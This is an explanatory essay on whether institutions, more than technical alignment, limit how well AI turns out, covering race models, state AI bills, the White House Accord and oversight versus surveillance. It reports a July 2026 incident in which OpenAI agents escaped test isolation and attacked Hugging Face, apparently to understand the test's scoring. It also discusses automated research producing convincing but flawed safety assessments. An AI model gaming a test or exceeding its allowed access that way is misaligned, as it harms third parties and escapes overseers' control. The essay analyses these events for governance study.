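# Are institutions the main limit on how well AI turns out? Cooperation among states and the risk that oversight becomes surveillance

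## What the claim says and the terms it needs

AI governance is the set of laws, public agencies, agreements and company rules through which people make and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. It overlaps with AI safety research, the technical study of how to build systems that do what people want without causing harm. Some analysts think that how well advanced AI turns out will depend more on governance than on this technical work. They argue that even if engineers find safe methods, developers may not use them, because nobody has the authority, information or incentive to require them everywhere they matter.

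A regulator lacks authority if the law gives it no power to inspect a model or stop a release, or if the developer is in another country. It lacks information if it cannot tell whether a developer has kept its promises. A government may lack the incentive to impose a strict rule because it could lose investment at home while the benefit spreads across the world. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes all three gaps. It says governments lack the computing resources, technical expertise and legal authority to evaluate companies' models independently, so agencies rely on what developers report about themselves or on access that developers choose to grant. The companies also have commercial reasons to resist costly rules.

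Safe practice exists in written plans. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with guidance from over 100 experts, found that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. It adds that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. The word "everywhere" in the claim also matters, because if four developers out of five follow a method, the fifth developer's model is as dangerous as it was before.

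### Three versions of the claim

People who agree that "governance is the real problem" may be agreeing to quite different things.

The weakest version of the claim is that governance is hard. This concerns governance alone, so evidence of slow or missing rules is enough to support it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group works mainly at Chinese research institutes, assesses how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from advanced AI. It uses 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation and worse on technical evaluation, compliance checks and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment covers what countries have set up but doesn't measure whether it works.

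A stronger version of the claim is that governance is harder than the technical work. Comparing the two requires a common measure of difficulty, such as years of effort, money, or the chance of success before some deadline. These measures can give different answers. For example, a technical problem might take a decade of research while the matching law takes only one vote, but that vote might never happen. The comparison also depends on how hard the technical work is, which researchers dispute. Some think present methods are close to good enough, while others expect future systems to differ from today's in ways that make the work far harder.

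The strongest version of the claim is that governance limits how well AI turns out more than anything else does. Economists call this kind of limit the binding constraint, meaning the one that would improve the outcome most if it were loosened. For example, if a bakery's oven is already full all day, buying more flour won't help it bake more bread.

An example with invented numbers shows how the versions differ. Suppose a good outcome requires that a safe method exists in time and that every developer who matters uses it. If the chance of the first is 0.9 and the chance of the second, given the first, is 0.3, the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Raising the first by ten percentage points increases the chance of a good outcome to 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30, while raising the second by ten points increases it to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Governance, which bears on whether developers use the method,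 is therefore the binding constraint in this example. If the two starting figures were swapped, the technical work would be the binding constraint.

That calculation leaves out how much effort each ten-point gain takes. If ten points of wider use took fifty times the work of ten points of better method, governance would still be the binding constraint, but a person with one year might do more good in a laboratory. So the strongest version of the claim does not settle where anyone should work. Technical work is also still necessary, because without a safe method the product is zero however good the institutions are.

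The two factors also affect each other, which multiplying them doesn't show. For example, a method is easier to require if it is cheap and simple. Some people expect that very capable AI systems, if they reliably did what people intended, would help solve the institutional problems too. If they are right, technical success would ease both limits. Others answer that better technical control also helps reckless or malicious owners.

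### Frontier models and the companies that build them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference defines the term by capability and deliberately sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Its definition also includes leading models in specialised fields and the agents that developers build on top of these models. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

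Few companies work at this level. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among the leaders, and the order changes often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of test scores. The developers rely on a similarly short list of suppliers. Chatham House names Nvidia and TSMC for chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for the cloud services that rent out computing power. These firms are overwhelmingly in the United States and China. Rules are easier to imagine for so few firms than for an industry of thousands, but the small number also means that each firm is large and well connected at home.

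As of late 2026, OpenAI's agents complete an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, judge that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

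### Training, running and counting compute

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training, for example by rewarding correct solutions to programming problems. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

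Because the weights are a file, people can copy them. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone with suitable chips can then run such an open-weight model where the developer cannot monitor its use. A rule that binds only the original developer does not apply to those users.

Both training and running consume compute, the computing power that the work takes. The unit is the single arithmetic operation, or FLOP. There are two ordinary ways to count it. One starts from the model. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token (a token is a word or fragment of a word), about two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. This rule of thumb suits models that use all of their parameters at every step. For a model of 200 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text it gives

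6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other way starts from the machines. Take 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose they do useful work at 40 per cent of that rate for 60 days, which is about 5.2 million seconds:

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The two results agree because of the figures chosen, but the agreement shows why compute interests regulators. Someone who knows nothing about a model's design can still estimate the size of its training run from the chips, how long they ran and how heavily they were used. Chips come from a handful of suppliers, fill large buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. A law can also specify a number of operations in advance, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists.

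Compute is still only a proxy for capability, and it is becoming a less reliable one. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model use more compute while it works out an answer. Measuring only the compute used in the initial training run misses both. Two models with the same training compute may therefore differ considerably in what they can do, and a model may become more capable after the regulator has calculated its training compute.

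### Alignment, governance and problems of shared interest

Alignment is the technical work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. One failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites the attack as an example of a wider tendency in frontier models to put a good test score ahead of what their designers wanted.

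An aligned system can still cause harm. If it does exactly what its user intends, and the user intends fraud, the victims can lose their savings even though alignment has succeeded. Governance covers whether the developer may sell the system to that user, who checks, and what happens afterwards. Companies combine governance with technical work when they adopt a rule such as "no release before these tests", since the rule is governance and the tests are technical.

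Two ideas from economics explain much of the trouble with incentives. The first is the collective action problem, in which each member of a group does better by acting one way, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off when everyone acts that way. At a football match, for example, anyone who stands up sees better, so people stand until the whole crowd is on its feet. Everyone then has the same view as before and sore legs, and no single spectator can fix this by sitting down.

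A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who did not pay. If a street lamp costs 100 to put up and is worth 20 to each of ten households, it is worth 200 to the street as a whole. But a household that buys it alone loses 80, so each would prefer that the neighbours paid. Public goods tend to produce collective action problems like this one, and streets generally get their lamps from a council that can tax everyone. A lower risk of a cross-border AI disaster is also a public good, but there is no world council with the power to tax.

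### Oversight of machines and firms, surveillance of people

Any rule about AI needs oversight, which means observing AI developers, hardware or systems in order to enforce the rule. Surveillance means systematically observing people, their communications or their movements. The difference lies in what is observed. For example, an inspector can learn about a building from a data centre's electricity meter, and about a model and the firm that made it from a file of test results.

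Other records do not fit neatly under either oversight or surveillance. A know-your-customer rule requires a provider to identify its customers and keep records of them. When applied to companies that rent out chips, the rule serves oversight of compute, but it also creates a list of people and organisations. A developer that scans conversations for attempts to design a weapon is monitoring its own system and reading what its users typed, so the scanning is both oversight and surveillance. Classifying a practice as one or the other does not settle whether it is justified. Courts authorise some surveillance, and an inspector could abuse oversight of a firm by passing its secrets to a competitor.

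Throughout this subject, enforcement needs information, and whoever collects that information gains power from it. A case from autumn 2026 illustrates both points. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. They concluded that development there, going by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking the conclusion. Mother Jones adds that such access depends on company policy, so the evaluator needs the continued goodwill of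 the firm it evaluates.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. That worry is plausible, and it applies to any inspector, including a government. An inspector given enough detail to see how a firm speeds up its research may also learn how to do it. The stakes are higher between states. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification (one party checking that another is keeping an agreement) if it requires outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

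For individuals, the risk is that oversight becomes surveillance. An agency that holds the customer records of every large cloud company can use them to look for an unlicensed training run, but also to find out which newspapers, opposition parties or foreign charities rent computing power, and when. Removing names from the records would protect those customers but make it harder to find out who ran the unlicensed training.

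## Why some analysts think institutions are harder than the technical work

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper wrote an essay against the question "What are your timelines?", which is common in his field. The question implies one decisive moment, after which humanity has either secured its future or lost it. Casper expects no such moment. He describes AI safety as an endless task that people will have to carry out through institutions that check those who build and use AI, and he thinks alignment research can do only part of it.

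### Casper's argument

If AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world and people survive, Casper thinks either one coalition will keep control of the technology worldwide or the technology will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely because global power structures are hard to overthrow, and a country that could dominate the world may still not do so. Nuclear weapons could have supported that kind of control in the 1940s, but no country achieved it. If AI spreads, some leading developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

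Alignment doesn't help with those developers, since it makes a system do what its operator wants. Casper says alignment would be enough for safety only if the combined effects of many AI systems on society could not cause a catastrophe, and if the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI with nuclear technology, where engineers have almost solved the equivalent technical problem, since power stations and bombs do what their operators intend. People still live under the threat of nuclear war for institutional reasons.

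Judging by the history of war and engineering disasters, Casper also thinks a future AI catastrophe is very unlikely to start with people who were following the best safety practices of their day. This assumes that the practices work. Suppose half of all developers follow best practice and each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, while each of the others has a 9 in 100 chance. The careful half would then cause one disaster in ten. If the practices stopped working on more advanced systems, the careful developers' chance would also be 9 in 100, and they would cause half of all disasters. Casper's conclusion therefore depends on how good the technical methods will be, which is what the two sides disagree about.

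Casper also thinks alignment research can do harm. Systems that are easier to control may reach the market sooner, and they are more useful to someone who wants to misuse them. He adds that AI companies benefit when people see the AI itself as the danger, because the companies can then become very rich and powerful by offering their own alignment work as the remedy. That is a reason to examine their claims closely, though a company can profit from a claim that is true. Casper would prioritize building governments' ability to deal with AI, making developers more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

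### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a related conclusion using the example of phishing. A phishing email typically mentions a close deadline and includes a link to click. The text looks like any other work email, and the harm is in the linked web page, which was not in the model's input when it wrote the email. A developer therefore could not reliably prevent a model from writing phishing emails without preventing it from writing emails at all.

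Disinformation poses the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts on social media did about 50 times as much damage as false ones. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise news stories accurately for someone who then added the misleading context.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses already protect people from phishing this way. They would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because it is easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than one request as it arrives. They also want outsiders to lead red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results from a system. A developer has little reason to look hard for a kind of misuse it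 can't prevent, since it would then have to admit that it was releasing the model despite knowing the risk. All of these measures need somebody with the authority to require them and the money to run them.

The argument has limits, and its authors state most of them. It is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They make an exception for material such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they say that aligning models is not useless. The phishing example is also weaker for agents than it was for the chatbots of early 2024, because an agent that writes the email and builds the fraudulent page behind the link can see both.

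Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense inside the model while others belong in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that deciding which takes skill. Cullen's position is closer to the original essay's than the titles suggest, since both sides would train a model to refuse some requests and both would keep the email scanner.

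### Replies to Casper

In a comment on Casper's essay, a technical alignment researcher objected that hardly anyone holds the position Casper was arguing against. Practically every alignment researcher the commenter could think of also talks about governance and competitive races. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, has left technical alignment for governance, and the evaluator METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Casper replied that he was judging people by what they do, and that large parts of the field work only on technical problems. The commenter found this circular, because anyone who defines the field as the people doing technical work will find that its members do technical work.

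Their deeper dispute is about whether better alignment is necessary. The commenter thinks humanity can avoid extinction in only two ways. Either nobody ever builds AI far more capable than people, or researchers find adequate safety practices and everyone who matters follows them. The commenter thinks that refraining, finding the practices and getting people to follow them are all very hard. Casper doubts that better alignment is necessary, because he thinks it more likely than not that researchers are already good enough at it. The commenter is among those who expect alignment to become much harder, and most of their disagreement about priorities follows from this difference.

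If the commenter is right, institutions are limited because no agency can enforce a technical solution that does not exist. A law may require developers to prove that a system is under control, but if nobody knows how to do that, developers can only break the law, obtain a meaningless certificate or stop. An institution could still make them stop, because enforcing a ban requires no technical solution. So the objection gives strong reason to doubt that regulation could make a dangerous system safe, but much less reason to doubt that institutions could prevent developers from building one.

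The commenter also compared the problem to research on dangerous viruses. Some laboratories take inadequate precautions, but inventing high-containment laboratories was still worthwhile. One group can make containment better and cheaper while another persuades people to use it. Casper agreed that such technical solutions should exist. He said he was criticizing only frontier companies and their allies, which he thinks give alignment more attention than its usefulness deserves.

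Another critic disputed the idea that the task never ends. This critic shares the hope that well-controlled AI would help solve the institutional problems too, and expects today's difficulties with coordination to last a few decades at most. Casper replied that this relies on human institutions eventually losing control to a small group, which he thinks unlikely. The critic denied relying on that, and said greater intelligence would let people solve most coordination problems by honest means. But intelligence helps most when people fail to see a solution, and less when everyone sees it but somebody gains by blocking it.

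Governance might become harder as AI improves. For example, liability law makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, but courts will find it harder to determine who that is when a system acts more independently and several companies have contributed to it. Controls on chips may hold up better because chips are physical objects. This is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured how quickly either kind of rule becomes less effective.

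### How to identify a binding constraint

In the 2000s, the economists Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco turned the idea of a binding constraint into a practical method called growth diagnostics. Advisers to poor countries used to give governments long lists of reforms. Since a government has limited money and political support, the three economists proposed that it first look for the obstacle whose removal would raise growth most.

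In their method, an analyst who sees firms investing little first asks whether finance is too expensive or projects earn too little. If projects earn too little, the analyst then asks whether the country lacks roads and skilled workers, or whether investors expect taxes, crime or corruption to take their profits. At each step the analyst looks for a symptom that only one of the answers would produce. For example, very high interest rates alongside plenty of promising projects suggest that finance is the obstacle. If credit is cheap and few firms want it, the obstacle is somewhere else.

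Economists measure how tightly a constraint binds by its shadow price, which is how much the outcome would improve if the constraint were loosened by one small unit. The binding constraint is the one with the highest shadow price. Loosening it may also ease or tighten the other constraints, so the direct gain is only part of the total effect.

Analysts can apply the method to AI. If institutions are the main limit, they should find developers leaving effective safeguards unused. If the technical work is the main limit, they should find developers who have plenty of money and strongly want to control their systems but still can't. Analysts may find both, and would then have to compare how large the two problems are.

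### A model with two factors

With *s* for the chance that safeguards work, and *a* for the chance that the developers who matter adopt them if they do, the earlier multiplication becomes

P = s × a.

The table gives two invented starting points and what ten more percentage points on either factor would add.

| Safeguards work (s) | Developers adopt them (a) | Good outcome (P) | Gain from ten points on s | Gain from ten points on a |
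|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

At the first starting point adoption is the binding constraint, and at the second it is the safeguards. In general, the gain from one more point on a factor is proportional to the other factor, so the lower of the two always binds. If adoption is at 0.2 and safeguards are at 0.1, for example, the technical work is still the binding constraint in this model. Anyone arguing that institutions are the main limit therefore has to show that the outlook for governance is worse than the technical outlook, not just that it is bad.

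The model leaves out cost. In the first row, ten points on adoption are a better purchase than ten points on safeguards only if they cost less than three times as much. In the second row, safeguards are the better purchase as long as they cost less than five times as much as adoption. Nobody has a good estimate of these costs, which are hard to predict because a change in the law may take years of campaigning and then happen in a week after an accident.

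It also treats the two factors as independent. Suppose researchers in the first row raise *s* from 0.6 to 0.7 by finding a method that is cheaper to use, so adoption rises from 0.2 to 0.25. The chance of a good outcome becomes 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, a gain of 0.055, which is nearly as large as the gain from working on adoption directly. Casper's worry about alignment research suggests that technical success could also lower adoption. If the same success made companies so confident that they rushed their releases, and adoption fell to 0.17, the chance would be 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.119, slightly worse than at the start.

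To account for a ban, the formula needs a third term, *b*, the chance that nobody builds the dangerous system. If that counts as a good outcome, then P = b + (1 − b) × s × a. Raising *b* by ten percentage points adds more than raising either of the other factors by ten in both rows, because it helps even when safeguards fail. It may also be the hardest increase to achieve, and the formula leaves out any benefits people would lose by not building the system.

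*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, applies similar arithmetic to real proposals, multiplying the chance that a government adopts a measure by a score for how effective it would be. A licence for frontier models has only a 0.08 chance of adoption but a "high" effectiveness score of 0.8, so the product is about 0.06. Broad liability for AI has a 0.18 chance but a "low" effectiveness score of 0.2, so the product is about 0.04. This ranking depends heavily on the value given to "low", and liability would come out ahead if that value were 0.4. The benchmark also has only three failed measures from after the tested models' knowledge ends, so there is little evidence for checking its adoption estimates against events the models could not already know about.

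### Where AI bills stop

American state legislatures provide better evidence on adoption. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, analysed 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. The yearly number of bills grew more than 35-fold over the period, but most never reached a vote of the full chamber.

They used a two-stage hurdle model. The first stage estimates a bill's chance of getting a floor vote, and the second estimates its chance of becoming law if it gets one. Multiplying the two gives the bill's overall chance of enactment. A single estimate might mix up the obstacles at each stage. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while support across party lines was the decisive factor for bills that got past this stage. A campaigner who spent all their time winning votes from the other party could therefore fail because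 the bill never left committee.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes two North Carolina AI bills with enforcement provisions that are stuck in committee, although legislators have voted neither down. One committee reported favourably on House Bill 934 in April 2025, and another did so on a substitute version in May. The bill then went to a third committee, where it remains. One participant in the research expected an executive order and an AI leadership council to come before any legislation. An earlier analysis of Congress by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin also found that AI bills stalled in subcommittees.

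The state study is observational, so referral to a specialist committee may be a sign that a bill is already in trouble as well as a cause of its failure. Legislators might refer a bill because it is complicated or because they want it to fail quietly. Most bills also fail anyway, and many of them may deserve to. Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, counted 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, of which 219 (about 21 per cent) were signed into law, and noted that most bills on any topic have a slim chance of passing.

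Legislatures are also passing more AI laws. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, even though policymakers often lack technical expertise. Khan and colleagues find that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. Public opinion could speed up this lawmaking. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a midterm exit poll in which AI and data centres strongly influenced the choice of more than half of voters.

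This evidence supports the weakest version of the claim, that governance is hard. It can't support the stronger versions, because the bill studies don't measure how hard the technical work is for comparison. Several more steps also separate a bill from a safeguard that developers use, and a state AI law may not concern frontier models at all.

### Institutions inside the technical work

In the argument so far, adoption depends on institutions and safeguards depend on researchers. A dispute about automated research casts doubt on that division. Frontier developers have proposed to solve alignment by having AI systems do much of the research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues against what it calls the "big" version of this plan. That version assumes that alignment research is slow because researchers, human or artificial, aren't capable enough, so progress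 would speed up as AI grew more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters have inferred from this that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

The position paper argues that the main obstacles are structural, and that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity. A laboratory with a thousand tireless AI researchers would still need people who can judge their results, agreed standards for accepting a safety claim and somebody with the power to delay a release. It could hardly assemble all of that in six months. But this argument doesn't measure how much each obstacle slows the work.

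In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much alignment research is hard to supervise because it is unclear what a good answer looks like. They warn that AI systems doing this research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if they weren't trying to sabotage anything. A company that followed every required procedure might then release a misaligned system in good faith.

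*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is more encouraging about problems researchers can measure. It covers ten known alignment failures and includes a comparison group of 28 people, each with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure. But the results apply only to failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can detect, and may not carry over to open-ended research. The experiments also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

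The disagreement is about whether better review would catch the mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues fear. If it would, an institution raises *s* directly by paying for independent review and waiting for the result. If nobody can yet tell a good assessment from a bad one, more reviewers won't help much, and the field needs a scientific advance first.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the clearest case so far in which both explanations fit. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI established that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that by August OpenAI was publishing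 details of how the agents had coordinated.

The incident can be read as a technical failure. The agents did something nobody at OpenAI had asked for, and METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI had money, skilled staff and a strong interest in avoiding such an embarrassment, but it could not make its systems behave or keep them inside the test. On this reading, the incident is what growth diagnostics would call a symptom of a technical constraint.

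The organisational explanation focuses on the people who ran the test, who decided how many agents to use, how far to trust the barriers around them and how closely to watch. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but were not. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, identified them as the likely source four days after the victim disclosed it. OpenAI did not have to run a test of that size before it could detect a problem within hours. A stricter rule about when to start, or a person with authority to stop the test, might have prevented the attack even with the same imperfect agents.

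Each reading identifies a change that could have prevented the harm. Well-aligned agents would not have attacked even though the test was badly run, and a better-run test might have contained the agents as they were. The incident shows that both defences failed, but to identify the main limit we would need to know which was easier to fix, and the incident doesn't show that.

### The White House Accord

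On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and as part of an effort to address Americans' fears about AI. The accord's wording is a good test of how much an institution can do without compulsion.

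The accord sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into technical systems or enter them in unintended ways. This last provision closely fits the July incident. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

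In the accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that government lawyers would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to believe something. The firmer word "will" appears at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also contains one stronger passage, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", but the accord attaches no penalty to that commitment.

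By law, agreements that CFIUS makes with companies to reduce security risks must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord partly addresses the first two requirements. Having an outside auditor helps if the auditor sees enough, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor checks whether controls operate as intended, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Reports go to the company's own board, so outsiders have little to monitor.

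Enforcement might still come indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), explains that regulators or private parties could bring a case for unfair or deceptive practices against a signatory that ignored its pledge. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company's departure from its pledge amounted to a material misrepresentation. Customers might write the four layers into contracts, and courts might come to treat them as reasonable care, even for companies that never signed. Voluntary pledges can become binding in this way, but it usually takes years and depends on somebody bringing a case.

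The companies have since accepted dates. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence leads. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account of the agreement. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor more easily than whether it believes in auditing. But the dates don't change the companies' commercial incentive to keep testing frontier capabilities. The former CFIUS official considers this the more important gap, since a company that holds back has no assurance that its rivals will do the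 same.

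## Why rival states and companies find it hard to slow down

A company that delays a model for safety may lose customers, staff and its lead if its rivals carry on. A government that slows its own companies may fear that another country will gain military or economic power over it. Game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the results also depend on others' choices, distinguishes two situations that look alike from outside. In one, each side would race even if it knew the other would hold back. In the other, each side would gladly hold back if its rival did too, but doesn't trust it to do so.

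### Two payoff tables

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to present the case for racing, then rejects that case. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental task. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
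| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

In an assurance game each side prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself. Here is one with invented numbers.

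| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by copying B, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. A therefore holds back if *p* is above 1/2. The threshold is higher if A has more to fear from holding back alone. If that outcome were worth −4 instead of 0, A would need to be more than 5/6 sure that B would hold back.

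Good information from inspections or published test results may raise *p* far enough to solve an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would race even with *p* at 1, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 for racing would cut A's payoffs for racing in the first table from 4 to 2.5 and from 2 to 0.5, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. A penalty above 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever B did.

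Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the payoffs in the first table are wrong. They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, who could steal the winning model or sabotage the project. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their numbers, A never does worse by racing. If B holds back, A gets 3 either way, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even the slightest doubt about B therefore makes racing the better choice. The game becomes a true assurance game only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, for example because the lone racer might lose control of its own system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such a disaster may be much worse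 than a rival's victory, but they leave it out of the table. Which game states are playing therefore depends partly on how dangerous the technology is and whether governments believe it is that dangerous.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rivals would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

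A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much capability counts. When it is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

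Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. One team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk ε of causing a disaster, which costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

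*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, the safety level is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. These are Nash equilibria, meaning no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at μ = 1.

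| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with the importance of capability at μ = 5 and hostility at *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five.

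The three researchers were surprised to find that disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about capabilities. When everyone can see everyone's capability, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, setting its safety level at the gap to the second team divided by *e*. For a fully hostile leader, *e* is 1, so a gap of 0.2 means an 80 per cent risk of disaster. This finding concerns knowledge of who is ahead, so it is not an argument against all transparency. An inspector could tell rivals only whether each had kept to an agreed safety level, without revealing who was ahead. In practice an inspector might learn both, and Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

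### How far to trust the model

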